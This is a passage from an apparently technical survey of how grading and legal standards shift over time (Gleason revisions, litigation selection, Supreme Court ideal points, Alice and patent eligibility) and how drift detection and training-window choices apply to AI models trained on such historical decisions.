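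Even with the outcomes hidden, the pathologists in the Swedish exercise knew that about half of the men in the group had died of prostate cancer, far more than in ordinary practice. Ji and colleagues warn that this may have led them to give higher grades. The researchers could retrieve and scan slides for only 67% of the men in the larger of the two patient samples, partly because some hospitals discard slides after ten years. They see no sign that the losses depended on the diagnosis, but an archive that kept only disputed cases would give a misleading table.

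The main difficulty in training an AI system on old grades is that a table of averages can't determine the new grade of a particular slide. It gives every old 6 the same 60% chance of being a 7 today, whether the slide shows well-formed glands or cribriform sheets. A model trained on those probabilities would assign the same uncertainty to every old 6, even though the revisions changed the grade only for particular kinds of tissue. A better approach is to have pathologists regrade enough slides to train a second model that predicts the new grade from the image and the old grade. That model can relabel the rest of the archive and send uncertain slides to a pathologist. A content platform that rewrites its rules could relabel its old moderation decisions the same way.

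### Whose grades an AI grader learns

GleasonAI, a system developed mainly at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, was trained largely on one pathologist's grades. Mulliqi and colleagues report that their lead pathologist, Lars Egevad, graded all 36,848 slides in the largest cohort, most of which were used for training. He also regraded samples of 41 to 72 slides from nine other cohorts so that the team could tell whether a disagreement came from the model or from local graders. Egevad also co-wrote the Swedish study of Gleason inflation. Relying on one expert makes the labels consistent, but the model will also learn any tendency he has to grade high or low.

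It is less clear which revision the model learned. The biopsies in that cohort date from 2012 to 2015, before and after the 2014 meeting. In their protocol, Ji and colleagues list as a limitation that the training and test grades may have followed different guidelines, but in the paper reporting the results they describe the guidelines as aligned.

*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) tested GleasonAI on 10,366 of the regraded Swedish cores. GleasonAI's agreement with the main pathologist was 0.86 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. It fell to about 0.7 when the researchers counted only the cores with cancer. Agreement was 0.83 for samples from 1998–2001 and 0.87 for those from 2012–2015, with overlapping confidence intervals.

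Because every slide now had a grade under the same rules, any drop in agreement on older slides would probably come from the slides themselves or from how laboratories had prepared them. If the researchers had tested the model against the original grades, a drop could have come from faded stain or from an older grading standard. Two general-purpose pathology models, UNI and Virchow2, did agree less with the pathologist on older samples, which suggests that they are worse at reading old slides. GleasonAI's steady result means that it can read old slides, but a hospital should still expect its grades to differ from those that doctors gave in 1998.

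The grading standard has changed again since these systems were trained on it. After 2019, ISUP and the Genitourinary Pathology Society disagreed about how to score intraductal carcinoma, which is cancer growing inside the prostate's existing ducts. Under ISUP's rules, a biopsy with 90% pattern 3 and 10% intraductal carcinoma could score 3+4=7. The other society left the intraductal part out of the score and noted it in a comment, so the same biopsy would score 6. For six years a slide could have two correct labels, and *Cribriform versus Intraductal* advised pathologists to state which version of the rules they had used.

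The societies agreed on a joint position in December 2025. *The Genitourinary Pathology Society and International Society of Urological Pathology Joint Expert Consultation Recommendations* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 of 30 pathologists voted to count intraductal carcinoma even when the rest of the cancer is in the lowest grade group. But it advises against grading intraductal carcinoma that appears alone, or counting it when it is clearly separate from the invasive cancer.

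An AI grader with the older rule built in can't apply those exceptions. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, trained a system on 2,115 slides from Indian hospitals that 27 pathologists had annotated. The annotators marked all intraductal carcinoma as pattern 4, so the system has no separate output for it, and Saraf and colleagues leave the reporting pathologist to recognise it. The system matched the reference grade group on 57 of 109 cancerous slides, and its errors were more often too high than too low. The labelling rule may have contributed to the overgrading, but Saraf and colleagues did not test this.

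A different design would make some revisions easier to follow. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, trained a model called GleasonXAI to recognise named features, such as glomeruloid glands, and then map each feature to a Gleason pattern. The project involved 54 pathologists, and the annotators often disagreed, so the researchers used the split of opinion on each part of an image as the training label instead of a majority vote. The model marked out the Gleason patterns slightly better than one trained on the patterns directly, with an overlap score of 0.713 against 0.691. However, the annotators saw an earlier Gleason score for each image, which may have influenced them even though they could overrule it.

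If such a model had existed in 2014, its operator could have followed the decision on glomeruloid glands by changing one entry in the mapping, without any new labels. If a revision redefined a feature, such as how large a gland must be to count as cribriform, pathologists would still have to look at the slides again.

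## Court win rates and judges' votes: did the standard move, or the cases?

When judges change their standard, the cases they decide change too, unlike biopsy slides, which stay the same when pathologists revise their grading rules. People decide whether to sue, settle or keep fighting by guessing what the judge will do. If courts become harder on careless drivers, insurers will settle claims they used to contest and injured people will bring claims they used to drop, so courts end up deciding different disputes. The plaintiffs' win rate, the share of decided cases won by the side that sued, can therefore stay level while the standard changes. It can also fall for years even if no judge has become stricter with plaintiffs.

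### Why close cases reach court

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) modeled this process by placing every dispute on a number line. In negligence cases, the further right a dispute lies, the more careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point, y*, on the same line. The plaintiff wins every case at or to the right of y* and loses the rest.

Both sides know where y* is, but neither knows exactly where their own dispute lies. Each makes an estimate with a normally distributed error, and works out from it the probability that the plaintiff would win. Call the plaintiff's figure Pp and the defendant's Pd. If J is the sum at stake, C the two sides' combined cost of a trial and S their combined cost of settling, they go to trial only when

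Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J

Otherwise there is some payment that both prefer to a trial, and the model assumes they agree on it.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025), a review of research on the model, explains why the gap between Pp and Pd depends on where the dispute lies. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs each side $15,000 more than a settlement, so the right-hand side is 0.3. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on y* and the defendant's falls one standard deviation to the left, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees a 16% chance that the plaintiff will win. The plaintiff wants at least $35,000 and the defendant will pay at most $31,000, so they go to trial. Now suppose the defendant's estimate is two standard deviations to the right of y* and the plaintiff's is three. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but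 the defendant now puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 98% and the plaintiff puts it at 99.9%. The plaintiff will accept anything above about $85,000 and the defendant will pay up to $113,000, so they settle.

The disputes that reach trial therefore lie mostly near y*, wherever y* is. As the estimates become more accurate, the trials cluster more tightly around it and the win rate approaches 50%, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) proves this limit. Priest and Klein also argued that the win rate would tend to stay constant over time even if the standard changed.

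A hypothetical example shows how that could happen. Suppose 1,000 disputes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, and the courts lower the threshold for negligence from 60 to 40, which favours plaintiffs.

| Which disputes go to trial | Plaintiffs' win rate, threshold at 60 | Plaintiffs' win rate, threshold at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 40% | 60% |
| Only those within 5 points of the threshold | 50% | 50% |
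| Those within 5 points, plus one in ten of the rest | 45% | 55% |

In the middle row, the disputes that go to trial are those between 55 and 65 before the change and those between 35 and 45 after it. Plaintiffs win half of these trials in both periods. Disputes between 45 and 55 would have gone from certain losses to certain wins at trial, but they all settle in both periods, so the change is visible only in the size of the settlements.

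### How much of the change survives

Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argued that the real world looks more like the bottom row. Selection reduces the change in the win rate without erasing it, so researchers can still learn something from a rise or fall. They argued in part that Priest and Klein had overestimated how well litigants predict outcomes. Priest and Klein saw that about 1% of American cases went to trial and inferred that the other 99% settled, but judges end many cases by ruling on motions before trial. Klerman and Lee report in their review that about two thirds of American cases settle, while in other countries often a fifth or fewer do.

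Gelbach (2013), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff’s Win Rate*, a working paper last revised in 2016, called this view "unduly optimistic". He showed that a change in plaintiffs' favour can lower their win rate. His argument uses a different kind of model, in which the defendant knows how strong the claim is and the plaintiff doesn't. In an invented example, a third of claims have a 20% chance of winning in court, a third have 50% and a third have 80%. Each is worth $100,000, a trial costs each side $12,000, and the plaintiff makes a single demand that the defendant accepts or rejects.

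The plaintiff's best demand is $92,000. Only defendants facing strong claims accept it, because they expect to lose $80,000 plus their costs. The weak and middling claims go to trial, and plaintiffs win 35% of them. Then the courts become friendlier to plaintiffs, and three quarters of the weak claims turn into middling ones. If every claim went to trial, the win rate would rise from 50% to 57.5%. But middling claims are now so common that plaintiffs do better by demanding $62,000, which defendants facing middling or strong claims will pay. Only the remaining weak claims go to trial, and the win rate at trial falls from 35% to 20%.

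If the same claims had become strong instead of middling, $92,000 would still have been the best demand, and the win rate would have risen from 35% to 44%. Klerman and Lee's proofs rest on assumptions that exclude the perverse case, and Gelbach objects that nobody can check those assumptions. For the number-line model, Klerman and Lee assume that the distribution of disputes is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its curve never bends upwards. The normal distribution has this property but Student's t distribution never does, even though its curve with 50 degrees of freedom is almost indistinguishable from the normal one. No data could settle which distribution is right, because no one can measure where disputes lie on the line. Lee and Klerman themselves note that in one version of the number-line model, a shift in plaintiffs' favour may lower the win rate if the litigants' errors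 are small enough.

The 2025 review treats it as well established that selection occurs. Its best evidence comes from Studdert and Mello, who had experts read the files of both settled and tried malpractice claims. Claims involving a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims without one. This fits Gelbach's setting, where informed defendants fight weak claims, at least as well as it fits a model where close cases go to trial.

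Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test of whether the win rate responds to change at all. Siegelman and Donohue reasoned that workers bring weaker discrimination suits in recessions, when new jobs are hard to find, and found that plaintiffs won less often in those periods. *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (Lahav and Siegelman, 2019) describes the drop as very slight. The test also concerns a change in the quality of cases, not in the law. It counts against the claim that the win rate never moves, but it gives little reason to trust the win rate as a measure of how far, or in which direction, the law has moved.

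### The fall in federal win rates

Lahav and Siegelman mainly study a much larger drop. From 1985 to 1995, plaintiffs' win rate in American federal civil cases fell from about 70% to about 30%, and stayed near there for the next twenty years. They count every ruling that ended a case in one side's favour, with or without a trial. If the rate had stayed at its peak until 2017, plaintiffs would have won roughly 570,000 more cases.

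Some of this came from a change in the mix of cases. In 1985 more than a quarter of the rulings came from suits to recover overpaid veterans' benefits, and the government, as plaintiff, won nearly all of them. These suits fell from 46,321 in 1985 to 634 in 1994, after Congress created a separate tribunal for veterans' appeals. Removing a quarter of the 1985 cases, all of them wins, would by itself lower the win rate from 70% to 60%.

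To separate the mix from the rest, Lahav and Siegelman used a method that economists apply to inflation, where prices and the quantities people buy both change. For each type of case i, let w be the win rate and n the number of rulings, in a base period 0 and a later period t. Their index is

W = Σ wᵢₜ√(nᵢ₀nᵢₜ) / Σ wᵢ₀√(nᵢ₀nᵢₜ)

The top and bottom of the index use the same weights, so only changes in the win rate within a type can move it. A type that has almost vanished, like the veterans' suits, gets very little weight in either period. The index fell by about 20%. From a starting win rate of 70%, that is a fall of 14 points, or 40% of the 35-point drop. The changing mix of cases accounts for the other 60%, though a different index would divide the drop somewhat differently.

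The remaining 14 points are hard to explain. Of the 28 largest types of case, only three had a higher win rate in 2016 than in 1985. Win rates fell in copyright, medical malpractice, car accident and insurance cases, which have so little law in common that no single legal development could be responsible. Because the total number of suits was falling, worse cases could explain the drop only if plaintiffs brought more bad cases and fewer good ones at the same time. Lawyers who are paid only when they win would also have noticed their losses well before ten years had passed.

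Judges' standards may have changed by more than 14 points, because settlement could have hidden part of the change. Lahav and Siegelman reach no conclusion about the cause and ask the courts to release more data, such as which judge decided each case and how each motion ended.

### Suits already under way

When a possible change has a date, suits filed before that date provide a better comparison. On 21 May 2007, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the US Supreme Court replaced a fifty-year-old test for dismissing a suit before the two sides exchange evidence. Many lawyers expected far more dismissals. Hubbard (2011), in *The Problem of Measuring Legal Change*, collected nearly 13,000 published rulings on motions to dismiss from the year before the decision and the year after. Plaintiffs won about half in both years, which could mean nothing had changed or that the litigants had adjusted.

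Hubbard therefore looked at suits filed before the decision but handled after it. These plaintiffs could not have chosen their cases with the new test in mind. If judges had become stricter, more defendants would have asked for dismissal, and judges would have dismissed a larger share of these suits, even if the success rate of the motions barely changed. Hubbard found no sign of this and concluded that *Twombly* had not changed how trial judges decided. But the method works only until the old suits run out, so it could miss a stricter reading that judges adopted over several years.

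### Justices who move and dockets that move

Supreme Court votes avoid part of the problem. Up to nine justices vote on the same case, so when two of them disagree, a difference in cases can't be the reason. But the problem remains when researchers compare one justice's votes in 1975 with that justice's votes in 1990, because the cases are different.

Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, built the best-known model for doing this. They used 3,450 cases from 1953 to 1999 in which the justices disagreed. The model gives justice j a position θ in each annual term t, running from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive), and sets the probability of a vote to reverse the lower court in case k at

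Φ(αₖ + βₖθₜⱼ)

Φ converts any number into a probability. The model estimates α and β for each case, and these determine the case's cut point, −α/β, the position at which a justice would be equally likely to vote either way.

Martin and Quinn modeled a justice's position as a random walk, so each term's value equals the previous one plus a random step. The variance they chose sets how large the steps tend to be. A variance of zero would keep every position fixed, while a very large one would mean estimating each term separately. They set it to 0.1 for every justice but one, which makes a typical step about 0.3. When they cut it to 0.01, several justices still showed clear trends, but at 0.001 most justices' estimated positions hardly changed over time.

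Harry Blackmun moved the most, from well right of centre when he joined the Court in 1970 to well left of it when he retired. When Martin and Quinn held each justice's position constant over time, their model put him at −0.04, almost exactly in the middle, which describes neither end of his career. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* that virtually every justice since the 1930s had moved. But Blackmun told a reporter in 1983 that he was no more liberal than before, and maintained that the Court had moved instead.

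The votes alone can't settle this kind of disagreement. Add some amount c to every justice's position in one term, and subtract βc from each case's α. The two changes cancel:

(α − βc) + β(θ + c) = α + βθ

The votes from that term can't distinguish "all the justices moved right" from "all the cut points moved left", because both give every vote the same probability. The model has to connect the terms by assuming that the justices' positions follow a random walk, which makes large jumps unlikely, and that the case parameters come from the same distribution every year. If the cases do change, the second assumption biases the model toward estimating that the justices moved instead.

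Suppose civil liberties claims are rated by how much the claimant asks for, and a justice accepts any claim rated 6 or lower. One year the Court hears ten claims, rated 1 to 10, and the justice accepts six. Some years later lawyers bring ten bolder claims, rated 4 to 13, and the justice accepts three. A model that assumes the two sets are alike will tend to estimate that the justice's limit has dropped from 6 towards 3. In the terms used for the lender, the case mix has changed on a feature nobody recorded, and the result looks like concept drift.

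Bailey (2021), in *Bridge Ideal Points*, argues that the mix of cases made the Court look more conservative in the early 1970s than it was. Martin-Quinn scores show the Court swinging sharply to the right and reaching a conservative peak around the time it legalised abortion and struck down the death penalty. Bailey estimates that the Court did move right but remained fairly liberal, and that it was voting on an unusually liberal set of cases.

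### Bridging observations

Bailey addresses this by adding evidence that connects different periods. When a justice writes in 1990 that the Court got a 1973 case wrong, Bailey treats the remark as a vote on that case. The case keeps the same α and β, so the model can place the 1990 justice relative to those who voted in 1973. In the example above, suppose the justice writes in the later year that the Court was right to accept an old claim rated 5. The justice's limit is then probably still at least 5, so in the model the fall in accepted claims must come mainly from the new claims being bolder.

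His data for 1950 to 2020 include 2,380 such statements by justices about earlier cases, 681 positions that presidents took on Supreme Court cases, and 42,415 that members of Congress took in votes, public statements, tweets and briefs to the Court. A senator who serves for thirty years and comments on cases throughout can link justices who never sat together. The senator's views may shift too, but votes in Congress help to track that.

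Other links come from the content of the cases. Bailey coded 360 Supreme Court cases as more or less conservative than another case, and did the same for 277 votes in Congress. For example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended the Act of 1964, so the cut point for supporting it must lie further to the left. These links depend on the researcher's judgement about which measure goes further, and don't require anyone to have commented on an old case.

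Bridging is a limited form of re-judging, in which the judges choose the cases. They have more reason to discuss famous old decisions than routine ones, and a judge may follow a precedent out of respect for settled law without thinking it was right. Politicians who praise or attack a ruling may be speaking to voters. The scores also place each person on a single left-right line, which could hide the changes in a justice who became stricter on crime and more lenient on free speech.

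### What a system can learn from judgments alone

An AI system trained on court judgments learns how courts decide the disputes that people failed to settle. Settled disputes produce no judgments to learn from, which is an example of the selective labels problem. The judgments may still be good enough for predicting the outcome of a case already at trial, as long as the standard and the parties' settlement habits stay the same. A lawyer deciding whether to settle needs predictions for a wider group of disputes. In the middle row of the table, where the threshold is 60, a system would have seen no judgments on disputes rated 70 or 90 and would have to extrapolate from those rated between 55 and 65.

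Whether the system would detect the threshold moving to 40 depends on what the files contain. If they recorded each defendant's carelessness accurately, the change would be obvious. The new trials would all lie between 35 and 45, and plaintiffs would still win 50% of them, but the old model would predict that they lose every one, so its errors would all be in the same direction. However, if the files were that informative, the two sides would probably have agreed about the case and settled. If the files instead contained almost no information about which side of the threshold a tried case falls on, the model would predict about a 50% chance of a plaintiff win in every trial, both before and after the change, and its accuracy would not reveal that the threshold had moved.

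Other records can help with this problem, but more judgments of the same kind won't solve it. In *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995), Waldfogel estimated the decision standard by comparing judges on both how often their cases went to trial and how often plaintiffs won. This method still relies on Priest and Klein's model being roughly right. Having experts review settled files, as Studdert and Mello did, depends less on theory but requires access to files that are usually confidential.

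Published opinions are easier to get. An operator could search them for passages where a later court says that an earlier case was wrongly decided, and use those passages to relabel the earlier cases. The new labels would cover only part of the archive. Bailey's data contain one statement by a justice about an earlier case for every 35 votes. If later judges never mention a decision, they might still have decided it differently.

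## Patent eligibility after Alice: a change with a known date

Lahav and Siegelman could not say when, or even whether, federal judges became harder on plaintiffs. American software patents are easier to study because their standard changed on a known date. On 19 June 2014, in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a computerised method of settling trades did not qualify for a patent. Within weeks, patent examiners were rejecting more software applications. Researchers can compare decisions made before and after the ruling, both in the technologies it affected and in those it mostly left alone.

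### What the Court changed

Section 101 of the US patent statute allows patents on new and useful processes, machines, manufactures and compositions of matter. Courts have long excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The patents in Alice covered a computer that acts as a middleman in a trade, so that neither side has to trust the other to pay.

The Court applied a two-step test it had used in a medical case two years earlier. A judge first asks whether the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what it covers, are directed to something excluded, such as an abstract idea. If they are, the judge then asks whether they add an "inventive concept" that amounts to significantly more than the idea. Running the idea on an ordinary computer does not count. The wording of section 101 stayed the same, so a system that read only the statute could not have detected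 the change.

*USPTO 101 Review* (2014) records that the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) sent its examiners preliminary instructions on 25 June, six days after the ruling. The new test applied to pending applications. The National Law Review points out that applicants had drafted thousands of these without considering the test, and that the applications contained little to show that the invention was more than a generic use of a computer. An applicant can reword the claims during examination but can't add new technical detail to the description.

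The office later softened its instructions twice. In an April 2018 memorandum named after the court case *Berkheimer v. HP*, it told examiners to provide evidence for any finding that part of a claim was routine and conventional. In January 2019 it issued guidance that sorted abstract ideas into three groups: mathematical concepts, mental processes and certain ways of organising human activity. As JD Supra explains, a claim is eligible if it recites nothing from these groups or any other recognised exclusion, and a claim that does recite an abstract idea can still be eligible if it includes a practical application.

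### The office's own study

In *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), USPTO economists Toole and Pairolero measured how these changes affected examiners' decisions. They recorded whether the examiner's first response to each application included a section 101 rejection, the kind used for ineligible subject matter.

A technology class counted as affected if a patent from it had appeared in a higher-court case about abstract ideas. That gave 33 affected classes, with a third of all applications, and 382 others for comparison. Anything that raised section 101 rejections everywhere, such as a stricter view of whether inventions are useful, should show up in both groups.

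| Share of first responses with a section 101 rejection | Before Alice | After Alice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected technologies | 21.1% | 28.3% | +7.2 points |
| Other technologies | 5.4% | 6.2% | +0.8 points |

Subtracting one change from the other gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 6.5 points. The estimate fell to 4.7 points when Toole and Pairolero compared decisions within the same technology class and by the same examiner, and controlled for the number and length of the claims. Their headline figure, a 31% rise, is larger because it compares May 2014 with December 2015 instead of averaging over the whole period.

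The method assumes that the two groups would have moved together without the ruling. They mostly did in the 17 months before it, with slight differences in September and October 2013. Rejections for other reasons, such as lack of novelty, did not jump in the affected classes after June 2014, which makes a general crackdown on software an unlikely explanation. The rise in eligibility rejections was 1.7 points larger for applications whose language was one standard deviation more abstract, as expected from a ruling about abstract ideas.

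The estimate is probably too low for software itself. A class counted as affected if it had even one litigated patent, so the affected group includes elevators, drilling and a class of organic compounds. If Alice also made examiners a little stricter in the comparison classes, the subtraction removes that part of its effect too.

Examiners also became less consistent with each other. Toole and Pairolero measured the variance of examiners' rejection rates within each technology class. In the affected classes, the average variance rose from 0.091 to 0.123, so a typical examiner's distance from the average grew from about 30 percentage points to 35. Relative to the other classes, the rise was 26% by December 2015. Some of the rise may be arithmetic, since rejection rates have more room to differ when the average is 28% than when it is 21%. If the variance had grown only in proportion to that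 room, it would have risen by about a fifth.

The 2018 memorandum lowered the chance of a section 101 rejection by only 1.6 percentage points and had no clear effect on consistency. The 2019 guidance lowered that chance by 11.6 points. A year later, the chance of rejection in the affected classes was down by 25% and the variance between examiners by 44%. The 2019 fall is larger than the 4.7-point rise after Alice, perhaps because rejections kept climbing between 2016 and 2018. However, the two estimates come from different datasets, and the later one doesn't adjust for the wording of the applications.

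### Rewritten claims

Patent applicants adapted to Alice, much as litigants settle different disputes when courts change their minds. A lawyer who once claimed "a method of settling trades using a computer" now had good reason to describe how the system cut the number of messages between servers. Because examiners saw different applications, the rejection rate could fall without any examiner becoming more lenient, just as the invented lender's approval rate fell when its mix of applicants changed.

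Toole and Pairolero dealt with this by keeping only applications filed before the ruling, much as Hubbard used lawsuits filed before *Twombly*. Their measure of abstract language barely differed between the applications examined before *Alice* and those examined after. They also looked only at the examiner's first response, which came before the applicant had much chance to negotiate.

Because the analysis is restricted to applications filed before the ruling, the sample shrinks over time. By December 2015, these applications accounted for only about 45% of rejections issued as a first response. With fewer applications per examiner, the examiners' rates vary more by chance. The economists adjusted for this, and when they ended the data in 2015, the estimated rise in variance shrank by about a third.

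### Predicting acceptance from the text

*The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues) collects 4.5 million patent applications filed between 2004 and 2018, in the wording the inventors first submitted. The researchers trained models to predict from the abstract or the claims whether the patent office would eventually grant a patent. They counted an application as rejected if the office had turned it down at some point and the applicant had then given up, and they left out pending applications.

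The models ranged from simple word counters (naive Bayes) to the neural language models BERT and RoBERTa. Every test had equal numbers of accepted and rejected applications, so guessing would score 50%. No model scored above 64% in any of the common technology fields, and the word counters did about as well as BERT. One model was trained on all fields and received the year and the field along with the title and abstract. It reached 62% overall but only 57% in business data processing, one of the fields most exposed to Alice.

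Suzgun and colleagues trained a BERT model on applications from 2011 to 2013 and tested it on earlier and later years. Accuracy usually fell as the test years got further from the training years, and it fell faster in semiconductors and wireless communication than in medical diagnosis. Models trained in one field also did poorly in most others. In business data processing, accuracy fell faster from 2014. The researchers suggest that growth in financial technology may be the reason, and they leave the effect of Alice to future work.

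The decay is weak evidence for the change in acceptance standards that they infer from it. A patent has to be new compared with everything already published, so an application that deserved a patent in 2012 could fail in 2018 under the same standard. The text doesn't capture the growing stock of earlier inventions, so its growth looks like concept drift. That growth would also matter most in fast-moving fields, where the model decayed fastest.

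The test design also hides part of Alice's effect. Every test set is half accepted and half rejected applications, so a rise in rejections across all kinds of application would not show up in the results. And if the researchers sorted applications by filing date, as in their main experiments, many of the 2013 applications would have reached an examiner only after the ruling. The "old" model would then have been trained partly on decisions made under the new standard.

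### Detecting a change without a date

Even when nobody announces a change, an operator can track how often the model disagrees with the institution. Let z be 1 when the model gets a decision wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Three widely used detectors process this stream of ones and zeros in different ways.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks the error rate e over all n decisions so far and its standard error:

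s = √[e(1 − e) / n]

The detector stores the values of e and the standard error s from when e + s was lowest. It issues a warning when e + s exceeds the stored e by twice the stored s, and signals drift at three times the stored s. The operator then trains a new model, usually on the decisions made since the warning.

The Page-Hinkley test, based on work by the statistician E. S. Page in the 1950s, keeps a running sum:

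m = Σ (z − z̄ − δ)

Here z̄ is the average error so far and δ is an allowance for small changes. While the error rate is stable, the sum drifts downwards because each decision lowers it by δ on average. The test raises an alarm when the sum rises more than a set amount λ above its lowest point.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a 2007 method by Bifet and Gavaldà. It keeps a window of recent decisions and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ decisions and a newer part with n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

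ε = √[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/α)]

it drops the older part. Here n is the size of the window and α limits the chance of a false alarm at any step. ADWIN thus chooses a new training window at the same time as it detects the change.

Suppose a model's error rate rises from 20% to 35%. The table gives the approximate number of decisions before each detector raises an alarm, if errors arrive at exactly these rates. The settings are δ = 0.05 and λ = 10 for Page-Hinkley and α = 0.05 for ADWIN.

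| Detector | After 1,000 decisions at 20% | After 10,000 decisions at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 210 | 570 |
| Page-Hinkley | 110 | 100 |
| ADWIN | 350 | 310 |

DDM gets slower as its history grows because it averages new errors with all the old ones. With 1,000 earlier decisions, the error rate over the whole record has reached only about 22.6% when the alarm sounds. Page-Hinkley is fast here because its settings suit a jump of this size. If the error rate stayed at 20%, these settings would give a false alarm about once every 13,000 decisions. But if the rate rose only to 24%, the sum would keep drifting downwards, and any alarm would be due to chance. ADWIN works without an estimate of the jump's size, but takes longer because it has to guard against false alarms at every possible split.

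Changes in patent predictions would be much harder to detect than the change in this example. The best models in the Harvard study were wrong about 37% of the time. If Alice had raised that to 42%, ADWIN would need about 3,900 new decisions after 10,000 old ones to detect the change. After 1,000 old ones, it could not detect the change reliably, however many new ones followed, because the old error rate would be too uncertain. Tracking section 101 rejections directly, as Toole and Pairolero did, avoids mixing the change with other reasons applications fail.

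A detector can also react to a change in the records. *Parsing the Impact of Alice* (Chien, 2020) reports discontinuities and missing labels in the patent office's data on rejections and appeals. If a field goes blank for some types of rejection, the model's error rate may jump even though examiners are deciding cases as before.

### Decisions that arrive late

The detectors count decisions, but an operator also has to wait for those decisions to arrive. Suppose a model predicts the examiner's first response on the day an application is filed, the response comes 18 months later, and examiners in the field issue 1,000 first responses a year. At any time, 1,500 applications are waiting for a first response.

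A ruling like Alice applies to all pending applications at once, so the model's errors start to rise immediately, on applications it scored 18 months earlier. The drift detection method (DDM), with a history of 1,000 decisions, would signal a change after 210 more decisions, or about 11 weeks. By then the model has made 210 new predictions under the old standard, in addition to the 1,500 that were outstanding on the day of the ruling. The operator can correct the predictions for applications that are still pending if someone kept a list of who received them.

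If a new rule covers only applications filed after it takes effect, the first informative decision comes after 18 months and the alarm goes off after almost 21. The effects of redrafting take just as long to appear. An operator who retrained a model in late 2014 would have had plenty of decisions applying the new test to old-style claims, but few on claims that lawyers had written to pass it.

The final outcome takes longer still, because an applicant can respond to a rejection and keep the case open. Applications that are quickly granted or abandoned enter the record before long disputes do, so the newest years of data over-represent easy cases.

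### How far back to train

After an alarm, the operator must choose how many past decisions to train on. A short window gives a noisy model, and a long one includes decisions made under an older standard. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies this trade-off mathematically.

Suppose that between one decision and the next, the standard changes the correct answer for at most a share Δ of cases. A decision made m steps ago may then follow a standard that differs from today's on up to mΔ of cases. Let d measure the model's flexibility (its VC dimension, which for a simple linear rule is about the number of weights). If past decisions followed their standard perfectly, the error from having too few examples would be about d/m. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total error is at most about

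mΔ + d/m

The two terms are equal when m = √(d/Δ), and the error is then of the order of √(dΔ).

With d = 10 and a standard that changes the answer for one case in 10,000 at each step, the best window is about 316 decisions, and the formula gives an error of 6.3%. Windows of 100 and 1,000 decisions both give 11%, nearly all of it from noise in the shorter window and from outdated decisions in the longer one. These figures are rough upper limits, useful mainly for how they scale. If the standard moved 100 times more slowly, the best window would be ten times longer and the error ten times smaller.

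The variation between USPTO examiners shows that they don't follow any rule perfectly. When similar cases get inconsistent decisions, the noise term shrinks more slowly, roughly as √(d/m). In the same example, the two terms are now equal at about 1,000 decisions, where each adds about 10 points of extra error. An institution with inconsistent reviewers therefore needs a longer window, even if its standard is changing just as fast.

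An operator rarely knows the drift rate Δ, which may change from year to year. Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that adapts to an unknown and varying rate. The bounds describe how well a learner can follow the labels, so a model that meets them may still reproduce mistakes in the labels.

### What the date adds

An operator who knows when the change happened can test one split of the record instead of searching all possible splits. In the example where errors rise from 20% to 35%, about 42 decisions after the date are enough for the rise to exceed two standard errors, while the detectors need 100 to 570. The date must come from outside the data, because testing the day on which the error rate seems to jump would produce far too many false alarms.

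Knowing the date also lets the operator separate training records from before and after the change. Section 101 rejections in the affected classes rose from about 21% to 28%, so anyone still using the old rate would be 7 points off. An estimate from new decisions alone has a standard error of 7 points after about 40 decisions, and the error shrinks as more arrive. Old records therefore start to hurt the estimate of a single rate almost immediately. A language model learning how examiners read thousands of different claims needs far more new decisions, and could keep using old records for questions that Alice did not change, such as novelty.

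Patent records need both a filing date and a decision date, because the standard examiners applied depended on when they decided, and applicants' drafting depended on when they filed. To see the change in the standard, an analyst can take applications filed before June 2014 and compare those examined before that month with those examined after it. To see the effect of redrafting, the analyst can compare old and new filings decided in the same later month. This second comparison is less reliable, because old filings still pending by then may be unusual in other ways.

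A comparison group can separate the effect of Alice from other changes that happened at the same time, which neither the date nor a detector can do. If the USPTO had hired a large class of strict new examiners in June 2014, rejections would have risen on the right date but in every technology, and subtracting the comparison group's increase would remove that rise. But the subtraction would also cancel out a standard that tightened equally everywhere, and the study would report no effect.

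### Changes since 2019 with less certain dates

The USPTO now keeps its eligibility guidance in the examiners' manual and warns people not to rely on guidance from before the June 2020 edition. It added an update on AI inventions in July 2024. In August 2025 it reminded examiners not to treat something as a mental process if nobody could practically do it in their head. Temple Law's *Navigating Patent Eligibility in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that, under this test, complex neural network operations generally don't count as mental processes.

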